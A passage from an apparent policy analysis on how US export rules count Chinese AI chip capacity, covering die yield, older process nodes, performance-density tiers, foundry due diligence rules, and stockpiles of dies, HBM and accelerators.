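| February 2025 | Huawei's latest AI chips | Nearly 40% | Financial Times, via TrendForce | Functional chips |
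| 2025, forecast for the end of the year | SMIC's AI chips | 30% | Morgan Stanley, via Wccftech | Usable chips |
| December 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Bloomberg, via Tom's Hardware and TechRadar | Unclear: usable or meeting every target |

The figures in the table can't establish a trend because they cover different chips from two companies, and most come from anonymous sources. Even a figure for an Ascend chip may not describe SMIC's manufacturing. Epoch AI cites a teardown which found that Huawei's 910C used dies from TSMC, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC.

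The reports also disagree about how high a yield must be for production to be commercially viable. Potkin puts it at 70 percent for advanced chips, while the Financial Times reported that Huawei's production line had turned profitable at about 40 percent. Both may be right, since customers who cannot buy Nvidia's best chips will presumably pay more for Huawei's. A low yield is therefore not enough to conclude that production is about to stop.

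Reports from 2026 are vaguer about yield. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* says SMIC's process still produces substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalent processes, but gives no percentage. SMIC's gross margin fell from 22.0 to 19.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The company mainly blamed depreciation, while the Chinese news site Sina put more of the blame on low yields at 7 nm, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026).

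Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's newest process, which is also used for the Ascend 950. The process fits slightly more transistors per square millimetre than TSMC's N6. To reach this density, SMIC has to use quadruple patterning for its finest wiring, while TSMC needs only double patterning. The extra steps create more chances for layers to be misaligned, which is consistent with a low yield, though a teardown of a working chip can't show how many others failed.

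There is therefore little basis for estimating the yield of flawless 910B dies more narrowly than 20 to 50 percent. With 80 candidate dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 80 percent, a hundred wafers would make between 640 and 1,600 two-die accelerators, before allowing for any shortage of memory or for binned dies. A single published figure within that range mostly reflects the yield assumed.

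### Which counts need a correction

To convert a count of wafers into a count of accelerators, an official needs the number of dies per wafer, the die yield, the number of dies in each accelerator and the packaging yield. An official who starts with a count of good dies needs only the last two, and one who starts with a count of finished accelerators needs none of them.

Huawei's plans for 2026 show how easily a chip count can go wrong. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company wanted to make about 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The two figures are roughly consistent, because each 910C contains two dies, and at a packaging yield of 80 percent Huawei would need 1.5 million dies to make 600,000 chips. An official who mistook the dies for chips would get more than two and a half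 times the correct number. One who applied the Financial Times's 40 percent yield to the 600,000 chips would get 240,000, which is too low because the 600,000 already excludes failures.

The American limits already in force do not allow this correction for yield. The January 2026 rule compares shipments of finished products, and the November 2026 rule adds up the ratings of chips in data centres. Under either rule, a seller could not use poor yield to justify counting 1,000 accelerators as 400.

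An estimate of a foreign factory's output should use the yield from the right date. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. Accelerators that Huawei finishes in December therefore come from wafers that SMIC started around April, so the estimate should use the yield of those wafers. If yields are rising, using December's yield would overstate December's output.

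A law that limited wafers, or converted wafer counts into accelerator counts, would also have to define yield. A manufacturer under such a limit would gain by reporting only the share of flawless dies as its yield, since a lower yield reduces its estimated output. The law could remove that incentive by counting every die the manufacturer sells or uses in a product, each at its own rating.

Failed chips can also matter because the parts inside them may be good. Patel and colleagues describe distributors supplying China with non-functional chips that carried HBM. A customs officer who counted only working accelerators would have missed this HBM, which was the scarcest input.

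### Whether low yield means unreliable chips

One argument for discounting a count of finished chips is that chips from a low-yield process fail sooner. This argument has some physical basis. A speck of dirt that cuts a wire kills the die, and the foundry's test catches it. A slightly smaller speck may only thin the wire, which then works for months before it fails. The same dirt causes both defects, so a factory with more dead dies will probably also ship more dies with hidden flaws.

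Hidden flaws would justify a much smaller deduction than applying the die yield a second time. Suppose there is one hidden flaw for every hundred fatal defects. At 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, about 1.3 percent of the good 665 square millimetre dies would have a hidden flaw, compared with 0.7 percent at half that density. The deduction would therefore be at most 1.3 percent, while applying the die yield again would remove 74 percent. The one in a hundred ratio is invented for illustration, but even at one in ten, only about 12 percent of the dies would be affected, and manufacturers can find some of those by running chips hot before selling them.

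There are signs of trouble with Chinese chips in use, but yield isn't clearly the cause. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Epoch AI attributes this to immature software. Ahmad and Wagner found that two of the three kinds of processor core in Huawei's phone chip couldn't sustain their rated top speed, and they suspect limits on heat, power or stability. If the same is true of SMIC-made accelerators, their ratings may overstate their performance. Officials would have to measure the shortfall, because they couldn't calculate it from the share of dies that failed at the foundry.

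To allow for breakdowns, officials need to know what share of installed accelerators fail each year. Data-centre operators can calculate this from their repair records.

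## Chips made on older process nodes

SMIC has made most of its AI dies on 7-nanometre processes, a generation that TSMC brought into volume production in 2018. Nvidia's current accelerators are made on newer nodes. Anyone who adds the two kinds together has to decide whether a chip made on an older node should count for less than its rating.

### What an older node changes

Nvidia built the A100 on a 7-nanometre process and the H100 on a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The two dies are almost the same size, at 826 and 814 square millimetres, but the A100 has 54 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. A designer using an older node can therefore fit fewer transistors in the same area.

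Each operation also takes more energy on an older node. At full 16-bit speed, the A100 uses about 1.3 trillionths of a joule per operation (400 watts divided by 312 trillion operations per second), and the H100 uses about 0.7, or 45 percent less. Some of that saving comes from better design, but the newer node probably accounts for most of it, since TSMC advertised the node as using 30 to 40 percent less power at the same speed.

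The A100 and the newer H100 do the same arithmetic. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations on a thousand chips at 40 percent utilisation. With H100s, the run takes about 290 days and the chips use 4.9 gigawatt-hours of electricity. With A100s, it takes about 930 days and 8.9 gigawatt-hours. The two models should be equally capable if the data and the number format are the same.

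The A100's TPP already reflects its older process node and is less than a third of the H100's. Reducing it again because of the node would count the same disadvantage twice, just as applying a yield rate to finished chips would count fabrication losses twice.

### The legal definition of an advanced node

US export law uses the node mainly to decide which factories may receive chipmaking equipment and American help. The trigger is whether a factory makes "advanced-node integrated circuits", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines separately for three kinds of chip:

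- A logic chip, the kind that does calculations, is advanced if its node is 16/14 nanometres or less, or if it uses non-planar transistors.
- NAND flash, used for storage, is advanced if it has 128 layers or more.
- DRAM, the memory inside HBM, is advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, if it holds more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if each die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked dies.

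In a planar transistor, the channel that carries the current lies flat in the silicon, under the gate that switches the current on and off. In the usual non-planar design, the channel stands up as a thin fin and the gate wraps around it, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Intel began selling 22-nanometre chips with fins in 2012, so a 22-nanometre chip can legally count as "advanced".

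Node names are an unreliable basis for a legal limit because each manufacturer chooses its own. The Bureau ties the logic limit to the 2016 edition of an industry roadmap, but relying on the roadmap for DRAM caused problems. Its 2022 DRAM limit was a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 18 nanometres. In December 2024 it replaced that number with the cell size and density that the roadmap gave for 18 nanometres. It then found that real memory of that generation had larger cells and lower density than the roadmap's theoretical model, so the definition missed some chips it was meant to cover. The Bureau widened both limits the next month.

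The conditions for selling chips to China also refer to process node. The January 2026 rule, as published in the Federal Register, bars the use of foundry capacity for chips the licence covers if that capacity would otherwise make chips of a "similar node or more advanced" for American users.

### Performance density

For finished chips, the Bureau uses a measure that reflects the node indirectly. Its 2022 rule covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China. The Bureau later explained that it had learned of uncontrolled chips that were nearly as good for training AI models. In October 2023 it dropped the test of link speed and introduced TPP together with performance density:

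performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

If the Bureau had limited only TPP, a buyer could have built the same cluster from a larger number of small, efficient chips, each with a TPP just below 4,800. These chips have a high performance density, so the second test covers them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sets two tiers of chip controls. The upper tier contains chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 at any density, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier contains chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Sellers of lower-tier data-centre chips can use a licence exception that involves notifying the government. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside both tiers if the maker neither designs nor markets them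 for data centres.

Take an invented data-centre chip with one 600 square millimetre die and a TPP of 4,000.

| Version | TPP | Applicable area, mm² | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units work | 4,000 | 600 | 6.67 | Upper |
| A quarter of the units are faulty and switched off | 3,000 | 600 | 5.00 | Lower |
| 55 percent of the units are switched off | 1,800 | 600 | 3.00 | None |
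| Same speed on an older non-planar node, using two dies | 4,000 | 1,200 | 3.33 | Lower |
| All units work, with a 700 mm² planar die added to the package | 4,000 | 600 | 6.67 | Upper |

The faulty quarter of the second chip still counts as area because the definition covers "all die area". If the maker had to exclude that quarter, the density would stay at 6.67 and the chip would remain in the upper tier.

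Nvidia's H20 shows how useful this can be to a seller. The company made it from the H100's 814 square millimetre die, with many units switched off or slowed down. Its TPP of 2,368 divided by 814 gives a density of 2.9, which keeps it out of both tiers. On a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same TPP would have put it in the lower tier. Escaping control this way means using a large, expensive die well below its capacity.

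Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area, probably to stop chipmakers from adding area just to lower a chip's density. The planar die in the last row might cost very little, but if its area counted, the density would fall to 3.08 and the chip would drop to the lower tier. HBM doesn't count either, since it is memory. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has no applicable area, so the formula would divide by zero. The practical reading is that only the 4,800 limit applies to it.

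The performance density rule is therefore somewhat more lenient for chips made on older nodes, but only if their total processing performance is below 4,800. Huawei's Ascend 910C, at 12,800, would be in the upper tier regardless of its die area.

### Counting at the factory

Foundries often can't tell how a finished chip will perform, so in January 2025 the Bureau issued what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is an upper-tier data-centre chip. It then needs a licence unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

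- A designer that the US government has approved or authorized attests that the chip's scores are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the transistor count is below the limit.
- A packaging company on the government's approved list attests to the same thing.

The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The regulation as corrected in February 2025 has no higher figure for 2028, which looks like an oversight. Before the rule, the warning sign for foundries was more than 50 billion transistors combined with HBM, but the Bureau found that chips with fewer than 50 billion could exceed the TPP limit. Because the new limit counts the transistors on every advanced logic die in the package, a customer also can't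 avoid it by ordering two dies of 29 billion each and having someone join them later.

The foundry can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the node can fit into a square millimetre. At 91 million transistors per square millimetre, typical for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 330 square millimetres. At 29 million, typical for 16 nanometres, it would need more than 1,000 square millimetres, which is larger than a chipmaking tool can print in one piece. The method overestimates the count, and would give the A100 about 75 billion transistors instead of 54 billion. In close cases the foundry can use the design file for a better estimate.

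The rule initially listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Authorized designers are companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly American allies, that let the foundry report on them. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave these companies until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, only applicants can be authorized, and only for 180 days.

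Each quarter, foundries must report which controlled chips they sold to authorized designers and how many. They must also fill in a form on each designer, stating, for example, whether it lacks a website, is overpaying or has ordered more chips than a company of its size would need. If another company does the packaging, the sales figures count dies rather than accelerators.

### The November 2026 changes

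The government has since stopped accepting transistor counts for many designers. According to National Law Review (2026), both attestations based on them are now unavailable if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in one of the countries that need licences for advanced chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of these countries at about 45, including China and five that the rule added: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Foundries and packaging companies also need a licence to send an upper-tier chip anywhere if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers can't become authorized, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

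A Chinese company might design a television chip with 3 billion transistors and have TSMC make it at 16 nanometres. Until November, TSMC could package the chip itself, attest to its transistor count and ship it. TSMC can no longer rely on that attestation, and a company headquartered in China can't become approved or authorized, so TSMC must treat the chip as a data-centre accelerator, however slow it is.

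According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had held back several shipments while it checked them, and a source said the rule affected phone and car chips. The presumption about 16- and 14-nanometre chips dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware describes it as new. The change is that the ways to overcome it are gone.

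BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the change as a way for the government to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. The problem is real, since Huawei obtained millions of dies from TSMC. But in 2025 BIS wrote that a foundry that does its own packaging would know definitively whether the product exceeded the transistor limit. For these companies, BIS now relies on the designer's identity instead of a fairly reliable measurement. That may catch more shell companies, but it will also hold up many chips that are useless for training AI.

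### CloudMatrix 384 and the NVL72

These rules apply to individual chips, but a buyer can make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell accelerators in one rack. The table uses the 910C's score of 12,800 and the score of 36,000 per Blackwell chip reported in National Law Review. The power figures are estimates that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in April 2025.

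| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei's figure divided by Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Compute dies | 768 | 144 | 5.3 |
| Aggregate TPP | 4.92 million | 2.59 million | 1.9 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power, kilowatts | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Kilowatts per million TPP | 114 | 56 | 2.0 |

A count of chips would make Huawei's system look more than five times as powerful, while its rated performance is not quite double. For that it uses almost four times the electricity, or twice as much per unit of performance. (Nvidia rates the Blackwell chips in this rack slightly higher than the lawyers do, which would raise the last ratio to about 2.3.)

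The older node explains only part of the difference in power use. Huawei connects its racks with thousands of optical transceivers, which also draw power, while Nvidia can use copper cables because its chips sit close together. The older node contributes indirectly to the transceivers' power use, since Huawei has to connect more chips when each one is slower.

### Power as a limit

The case for discounting older chips is strongest where electricity is scarce. A data centre with 10 megawatts for computing could run 68 of Nvidia's racks, totalling 176 million TPP, or 17 of Huawei's systems, totalling 84 million. If power is limited but chips are not, an operator using the older node gets about half the computing capacity.

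If chips are scarce, the discount is wrong. An operator that can buy only eight CloudMatrix systems has 39 million TPP and uses less than half of its 10 megawatts. More efficient chips with the same total rating would lower its bill but wouldn't let it do any more computing. The same reasoning that applied to dies and memory applies here:

usable capacity = the smaller of (total rated performance of the chips, available power ÷ power per unit of performance)

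China as a whole looks much more like the second operator. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If each needed as much power as a 910C in a CloudMatrix, about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the network, they would draw 2.2 gigawatts and use 19 terawatt-hours a year. China generates more than 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, over twice as much as the United States, so the chips would use about 0.2 percent of its electricity. At 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one chip would cost about $1,000 a year. Matching Nvidia's efficiency would save roughly half of that, but a government that can't buy the newer chips can easily afford the difference.

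A national total hides local shortages. Accelerators need a building with a large grid connection and enough cooling, and a country with plenty of power stations can still have too few such buildings. A shortage would justify leaving particular chips that have no power yet out of the count, but not halving the rating of every 7-nanometre chip in the country.

The number of chips in a training run is a better reason for caution. To match a cluster of 10,000 Blackwell chips, Huawei would need about 28,000 910Cs, with more network links that can cause delays and more parts that can fail. Any resulting loss would lower utilisation, which engineers can measure on real workloads. Utilisation depends on the network and software as well as the node, so a fixed discount for 7-nanometre chips would underestimate the usable compute of a well-built cluster and overestimate that of a badly built one.

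Power is more useful as a clue to undeclared capacity, because an outsider can often see a data centre's substation and cooling equipment but not the chips inside. In guidance issued in May 2025, the Bureau told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. A 10-megawatt site could hold 84 or 176 million TPP depending on the node its chips were made on, so an inspector needs some idea of the node to convert power into TPP. A 10-megawatt screen also misses small sites. Five NVL72 racks draw only about 0.7 megawatts but exceed the 12 million TPP in the November rule on remote access.

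Estimates of computing capacity that start from wafer counts should also account for the process node. The 910C delivers about 9.6 points of TPP per square millimetre of compute die, and the H100 about 19.4. An analyst who assumed the H100's figure for SMIC's wafers would therefore overestimate Huawei's capacity by a factor of about two, even if yields were equal.

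## Stockpiled chips, dies and memory

An estimate of SMIC's output for 2026, even one corrected for yield and node, leaves out everything China already held on 1 January. Output is a flow, measured in chips per year, whereas the chips a country holds on a particular date are a stock. Export licences regulate flows, so a new licence requirement stops shipments from the day it takes effect but doesn't affect chips that have already arrived.

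In December 2026 Eastland reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, but any it had already delivered can keep training models for years. Buyers know this, so they have a reason to buy early when they expect a limit. Announcing a limit in advance can therefore increase the stockpile that officials want to keep down.

### What buyers can store

Finished accelerators are the simplest to store, because using them later requires only a building with power, cooling and a network. Dies and HBM also keep well in dry storage, but they can't compute anything until a packaging plant joins them. Patel and colleagues think Huawei also stockpiles the switches that connect its accelerators.

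A stockpile of dies can make only a fixed number of accelerators, but an extra chipmaking machine, such as an etcher, raises a factory's output every year until it wears out or lacks spare parts. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands follow American controls on these machines about six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. The memory maker CXMT bought years' worth in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it, though Washington had not done so by September 2025.

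A government can still weaken a stockpile of chipmaking machines after the sale by restricting maintenance. According to Eastland, the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, would require companies such as the Dutch lithography machine maker ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines. An earlier draft would have banned the servicing outright.

### The stockpiles on record

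In 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. That sum is consistent with Patel and colleagues' estimate of 2.9 million dies. If a wafer cost about $10,000, the money bought 50,000 wafers, with room for about 4 million dies. Getting 2.9 million working dies from them would mean a yield of 73 percent, which is plausible for TSMC. Patel and colleagues say Huawei relied on this stockpile through 2024 and 2025. In September 2025 they expected it to run out by about June 2026.

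The HBM stockpile grew faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024 but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with its HBM controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, more than half of the 13 million China had accumulated. At eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 80 percent, 7 million stacks are enough for 700,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than the 653,000 Huawei was on course to ship in all of 2025.

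Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks of memory, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Allowing for packaging failures, it estimates that Huawei used about 1.5 million stacks in 300,000 910Bs and 6.1 million in 610,000 910Cs. That leaves 2.8 million at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises the number of additional 910Cs to 430,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and saved some of its own, though it calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative.

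Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. That date is hard to reconcile with their own forecast of 805,000 accelerators for 2025, which would have used only about 7.3 million stacks. Epoch AI's model assumes the stockpile runs out during 2026, which fits those shipments better, but nobody has counted Huawei's stock. The 430,000 910Cs would also need almost 1.1 million dies, from SMIC or from whatever remains of TSMC's supply.

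Less is known about Nvidia's chips. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. The Bureau released its new rule on 17 October and planned for it to take effect 30 days later. Nvidia then told investors that on 23 October the government had made the licence requirement effective immediately for its main data-centre chips. Nvidia didn't say how many chips it had delivered in those six days, so the orders don't show how many Chinese companies received before the deadline.

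High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, assembled an older and better-known stockpile of about 10,000 A100s before the first American controls in October 2022.

### From one year's stock to the next

The calculation for a stock of accelerators is short:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start − failures − retirements + new working accelerators

The last term counts finished accelerators, so it needs no further correction for yield. The two losses are harder to measure.

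Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has some of the better data on chip failure. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta traced 148 unexpected interruptions to faulty processors and 72 to their HBM. That is 220 faults in about 2,420 chip-years, or about 9 per 100 chips per year. The rate of permanent loss is probably lower, because a reset or repair can get some faulty chips working again.

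Owners decide when to retire chips, and they often wait a long time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran its Titan supercomputer, which had 18,688 Nvidia processors, for almost seven years, although it had to replace thousands of them. Microsoft kept offering cloud machines with Nvidia's K80, released in 2014, until 2023. A buyer who can't legally get anything newer will presumably keep old chips even longer.

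Suppose all 100,000 of the A800s ordered for 2023 had arrived by the end of that year, and nobody retired any. About 75,000 would still work at the end of 2026 if 9 percent failed each year, or 91,000 if 3 percent did. Most of the chips bought before a control on new sales would therefore still be available three years after it. Chips in storage also avoid most of the wear, so estimating failures from their age would overstate how many have failed.

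### A die bank that waits for memory

Stored dies should be counted separately from finished accelerators, because they become accelerators only once the maker has memory for them. Suppose a company makes a chip that, like the 910C, needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM. It starts with a million stored dies and 200,000 working accelerators. It produces 400,000 good dies a year, has a packaging yield of 80 percent and loses 5 percent of its accelerators each year. For the first two years it can get only 800,000 HBM stacks a year. In the third year it gets 7.2 million, slightly more than Samsung reportedly sent to China in December 2024.

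| Year | Stacks of memory arriving | Accelerators finished | Dies left at the end of the year | Working accelerators at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 800,000 | 80,000 | 1,200,000 | 270,000 |
| 2 | 800,000 | 80,000 | 1,400,000 | 336,500 |
| 3 | 7,200,000 | 720,000 | 0 | 1,040,000 |

A forecaster who assumed that the third year would be like the first two would predict 80,000 new accelerators and a stock of about 400,000. The true stock is 2.6 times as large. Counting wafers wouldn't have helped much, since the 400,000 dies made in the third year are enough for only 160,000 accelerators. Most of the dies in that year's accelerators came from wafers that the factory had processed earlier, when nothing seemed to be happening. (A real packaging plant might need more than a year to assemble so many, which would delay the jump without making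 it smaller.)

Something like this could happen in China. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 accelerators in 2025, instead of 805,000, if it had found memory for every available die. The dies for the other 370,000 had no memory to go with them. For 2026, they estimated more than 5 million 910Cs with enough memory and about 300,000 without it. The higher figure assumes that SMIC would keep making dies even when there was no memory for them, which seems unlikely. But the gap between the estimates shows why relaxing the HBM controls, as China has asked, could raise output much faster than any forecast based on recent production would suggest.

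### "Shipped", "access", "located" and "installed"

Whether a stored chip counts towards a legal limit can depend on a single word.

The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), counts chips that have been shipped. It caps exports of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States, with both amounts measured in total TPP. The American total runs from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so it never falls. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000, even if 100,000 of the million had since failed and another 200,000 had never been unpacked. H200s in Nvidia's own warehouse would not count toward the American total.

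Because the total accumulates, a seller that had exported nothing for two years could apply to send all 500,000 at once, provided it met the rule's other conditions.

The November 2026 rule uses access as its criterion. Its threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A stored accelerator gives nobody access, but the rule also covers data centres that will provide such access in future, so a supplier who knows that the accelerator is meant for one of them needs a licence before sending it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad become subject to the rule if their owner starts using them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, so the rule can affect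 chips sold years before it started.

The April 2026 U.S. House discussion draft of the SCALE Act would require the Commerce Secretary to measure the AI hardware "located" in the countries of concern or owned by their companies. But its ceiling on those countries' total capacity applies to hardware "installed" there or "accessible" to their companies. An accelerator still in its crate in Shenzhen is located in China but not installed there.

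The American side of the comparison has a third wording, hardware "physically present in and intended for use within" the United States, which would include chips still in crates. Suppose the United States had 20 million accelerators and China had 1 million of the same kind, and each kept a fifth in storage. China would have 5 percent of the American total if both sides counted everything, but only 4 percent under the draft's wording, which would leave out China's stored chips. Lawyers could argue that a company has access to a crate in its own warehouse, which would restore the 5 percent, but then the word "installed" would hardly matter. Using "located" throughout would be simpler.

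| Item | "Shipped" (January 2026 rule) | "Access" (November 2026 rule) | "Located" (SCALE Act draft) | "Installed" (SCALE Act draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported H200 in a crate in China | Counts as an export | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Huawei accelerator in a crate in China | No | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| H100 in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents | No | Yes | Only if a Chinese company owns or controls it | No, but counts as "accessible" |
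| HBM in a Chinese warehouse | No | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| H200 that an American customer has scrapped | Still counts in the American total | No | No | No |

HBM is in the table because the draft defines AI hardware by its export classification, and HBM has the same classification number as accelerators, 3A090. A large stockpile of HBM would add nothing to China's total processing performance but could add a lot to the draft's separate measure of memory. The November rule excludes HBM.

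### Whether idle chips should count in full

Counting idle chips overstates how much computing their owner can do today. Some idle chips are spares. At the fault rate in Meta's training run, a cluster of 16,384 H100s would have about 1,500 chip faults a year, so an operator who keeps a few hundred replacements isn't hoarding. A chip stored for four years will also be much slower than the chips on sale by then. Dies without memory may never become accelerators.

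One reason to count idle chips is that their owner can switch them on. If a data centre has spare power, technicians can install a crated accelerator within weeks, while a new wafer takes several months to become a packaged Ascend chip. In a crisis, stored chips would therefore add to a country's capacity long before new production could. If a cap left out idle chips, an owner could also comply by switching some off before an inspection.

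The reply seems convincing for finished accelerators, at least if the purpose is to cap how much a rival could compute. Old chips need no separate discount for age because their TPP is already low. A rule could exempt a small share of each cluster as spares, based on measured failure rates, without exempting whole warehouses of chips.

The fair way to count stockpiled dies and memory is by how many working accelerators they could make together. At the end of the second year in the worked example, that number is zero, because the maker has 1.4 million dies and no memory. Officials should still report the dies separately, since one large delivery of memory would let the maker turn them into 560,000 accelerators.

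### Shortening the gap

The most direct remedy is to give buyers less time. The Bureau put the November 2026 rule into effect on 19 November, three days after filing it for public inspection, while the HBM controls had left a gap of 29 days. But a shorter gap doesn't stop buyers from stockpiling when they hear about a rule months in advance. Patel and colleagues say officials and the press had signalled the HBM controls long before December 2024, and Samsung delivered 4.4 million of its 11.4 million stacks outside the gap. Immediate effect would have stopped at most the other 7 million, and buyers who expected no gap would have ordered some of those sooner. Immediate effect also prevents companies from pointing out mistakes before a rule starts.

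According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November savings clause lets shipments already on their way on the day of publication finish under the old rules if they are completed within 30 days, by 19 December 2026. The clause is hard to exploit because only goods already in transit qualify. The delay in the HBM rule was far more generous, as exporters could take new orders and ship them until the last day of the delay. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

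According to National Law Review, the Bureau also maintains that its 2023 rule already barred data centres in other countries from providing this kind of computing to Chinese companies, so operators can't assume that their older arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims contestable, and WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules. Punishing people for relying on that advice would be a poor way to deal with a stockpile.

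None of this affects chips or dies already inside China, but controls on components can, because a stockpile of one part is useless without the others. The HBM controls left Huawei with dies that it could not use. A component control has to start before the buyer has stockpiled the component, and it becomes less effective when designers find a substitute, as Huawei apparently did with the slower memory in the Ascend 950PR.

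### Declarations and location checks

A regulator can count a stock by asking its holders. The November rule already requires reports on some transactions. According to The National Law Review, American companies can receive chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports listing the product, TPP, quantity, date and parties for each transaction. Adding up these reports would give a rough estimate of the stock, but someone would still have to subtract failed chips and track resales.

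Holders can also lie. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers to China. According to *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. An inspector who only counted boxes would have missed this. A much better test would be to make a random sample of the servers run a calculation that only the real chips could finish in time.

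The Chip Security Act would let the government check the chips themselves. The Senate bill (US Congress) would have required location verification on advanced chips before export, starting 180 days after enactment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the legislation in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By June, a House amendment (US House of Representatives, 2026) had extended the deadline to a year and loosened the requirement to a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. According to a PolicyRisk summary, the Commerce Department could also record each exported chip's location and user, creating a running inventory.

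The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final package, which Congress still had to pass. She describes the requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

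On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to Eastland, the software can track the location of processors for government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. The software makes it difficult to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for chips that are running and connected to a network.

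A stored chip has no power and can't respond to a location check, so the system can't distinguish a spare in Singapore from a smuggled chip on its way to Shenzhen. The Act would also leave out Huawei's accelerators, bare dies, and chips exported before the deadline, although the June text does cover transfers within a foreign country, so it could apply to an older chip when its owner resells it. For newer chips, the Commerce Department could partly address the storage problem by requiring owners to declare any chip they take offline and to produce it on request.

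## Estimating how much capacity a country has

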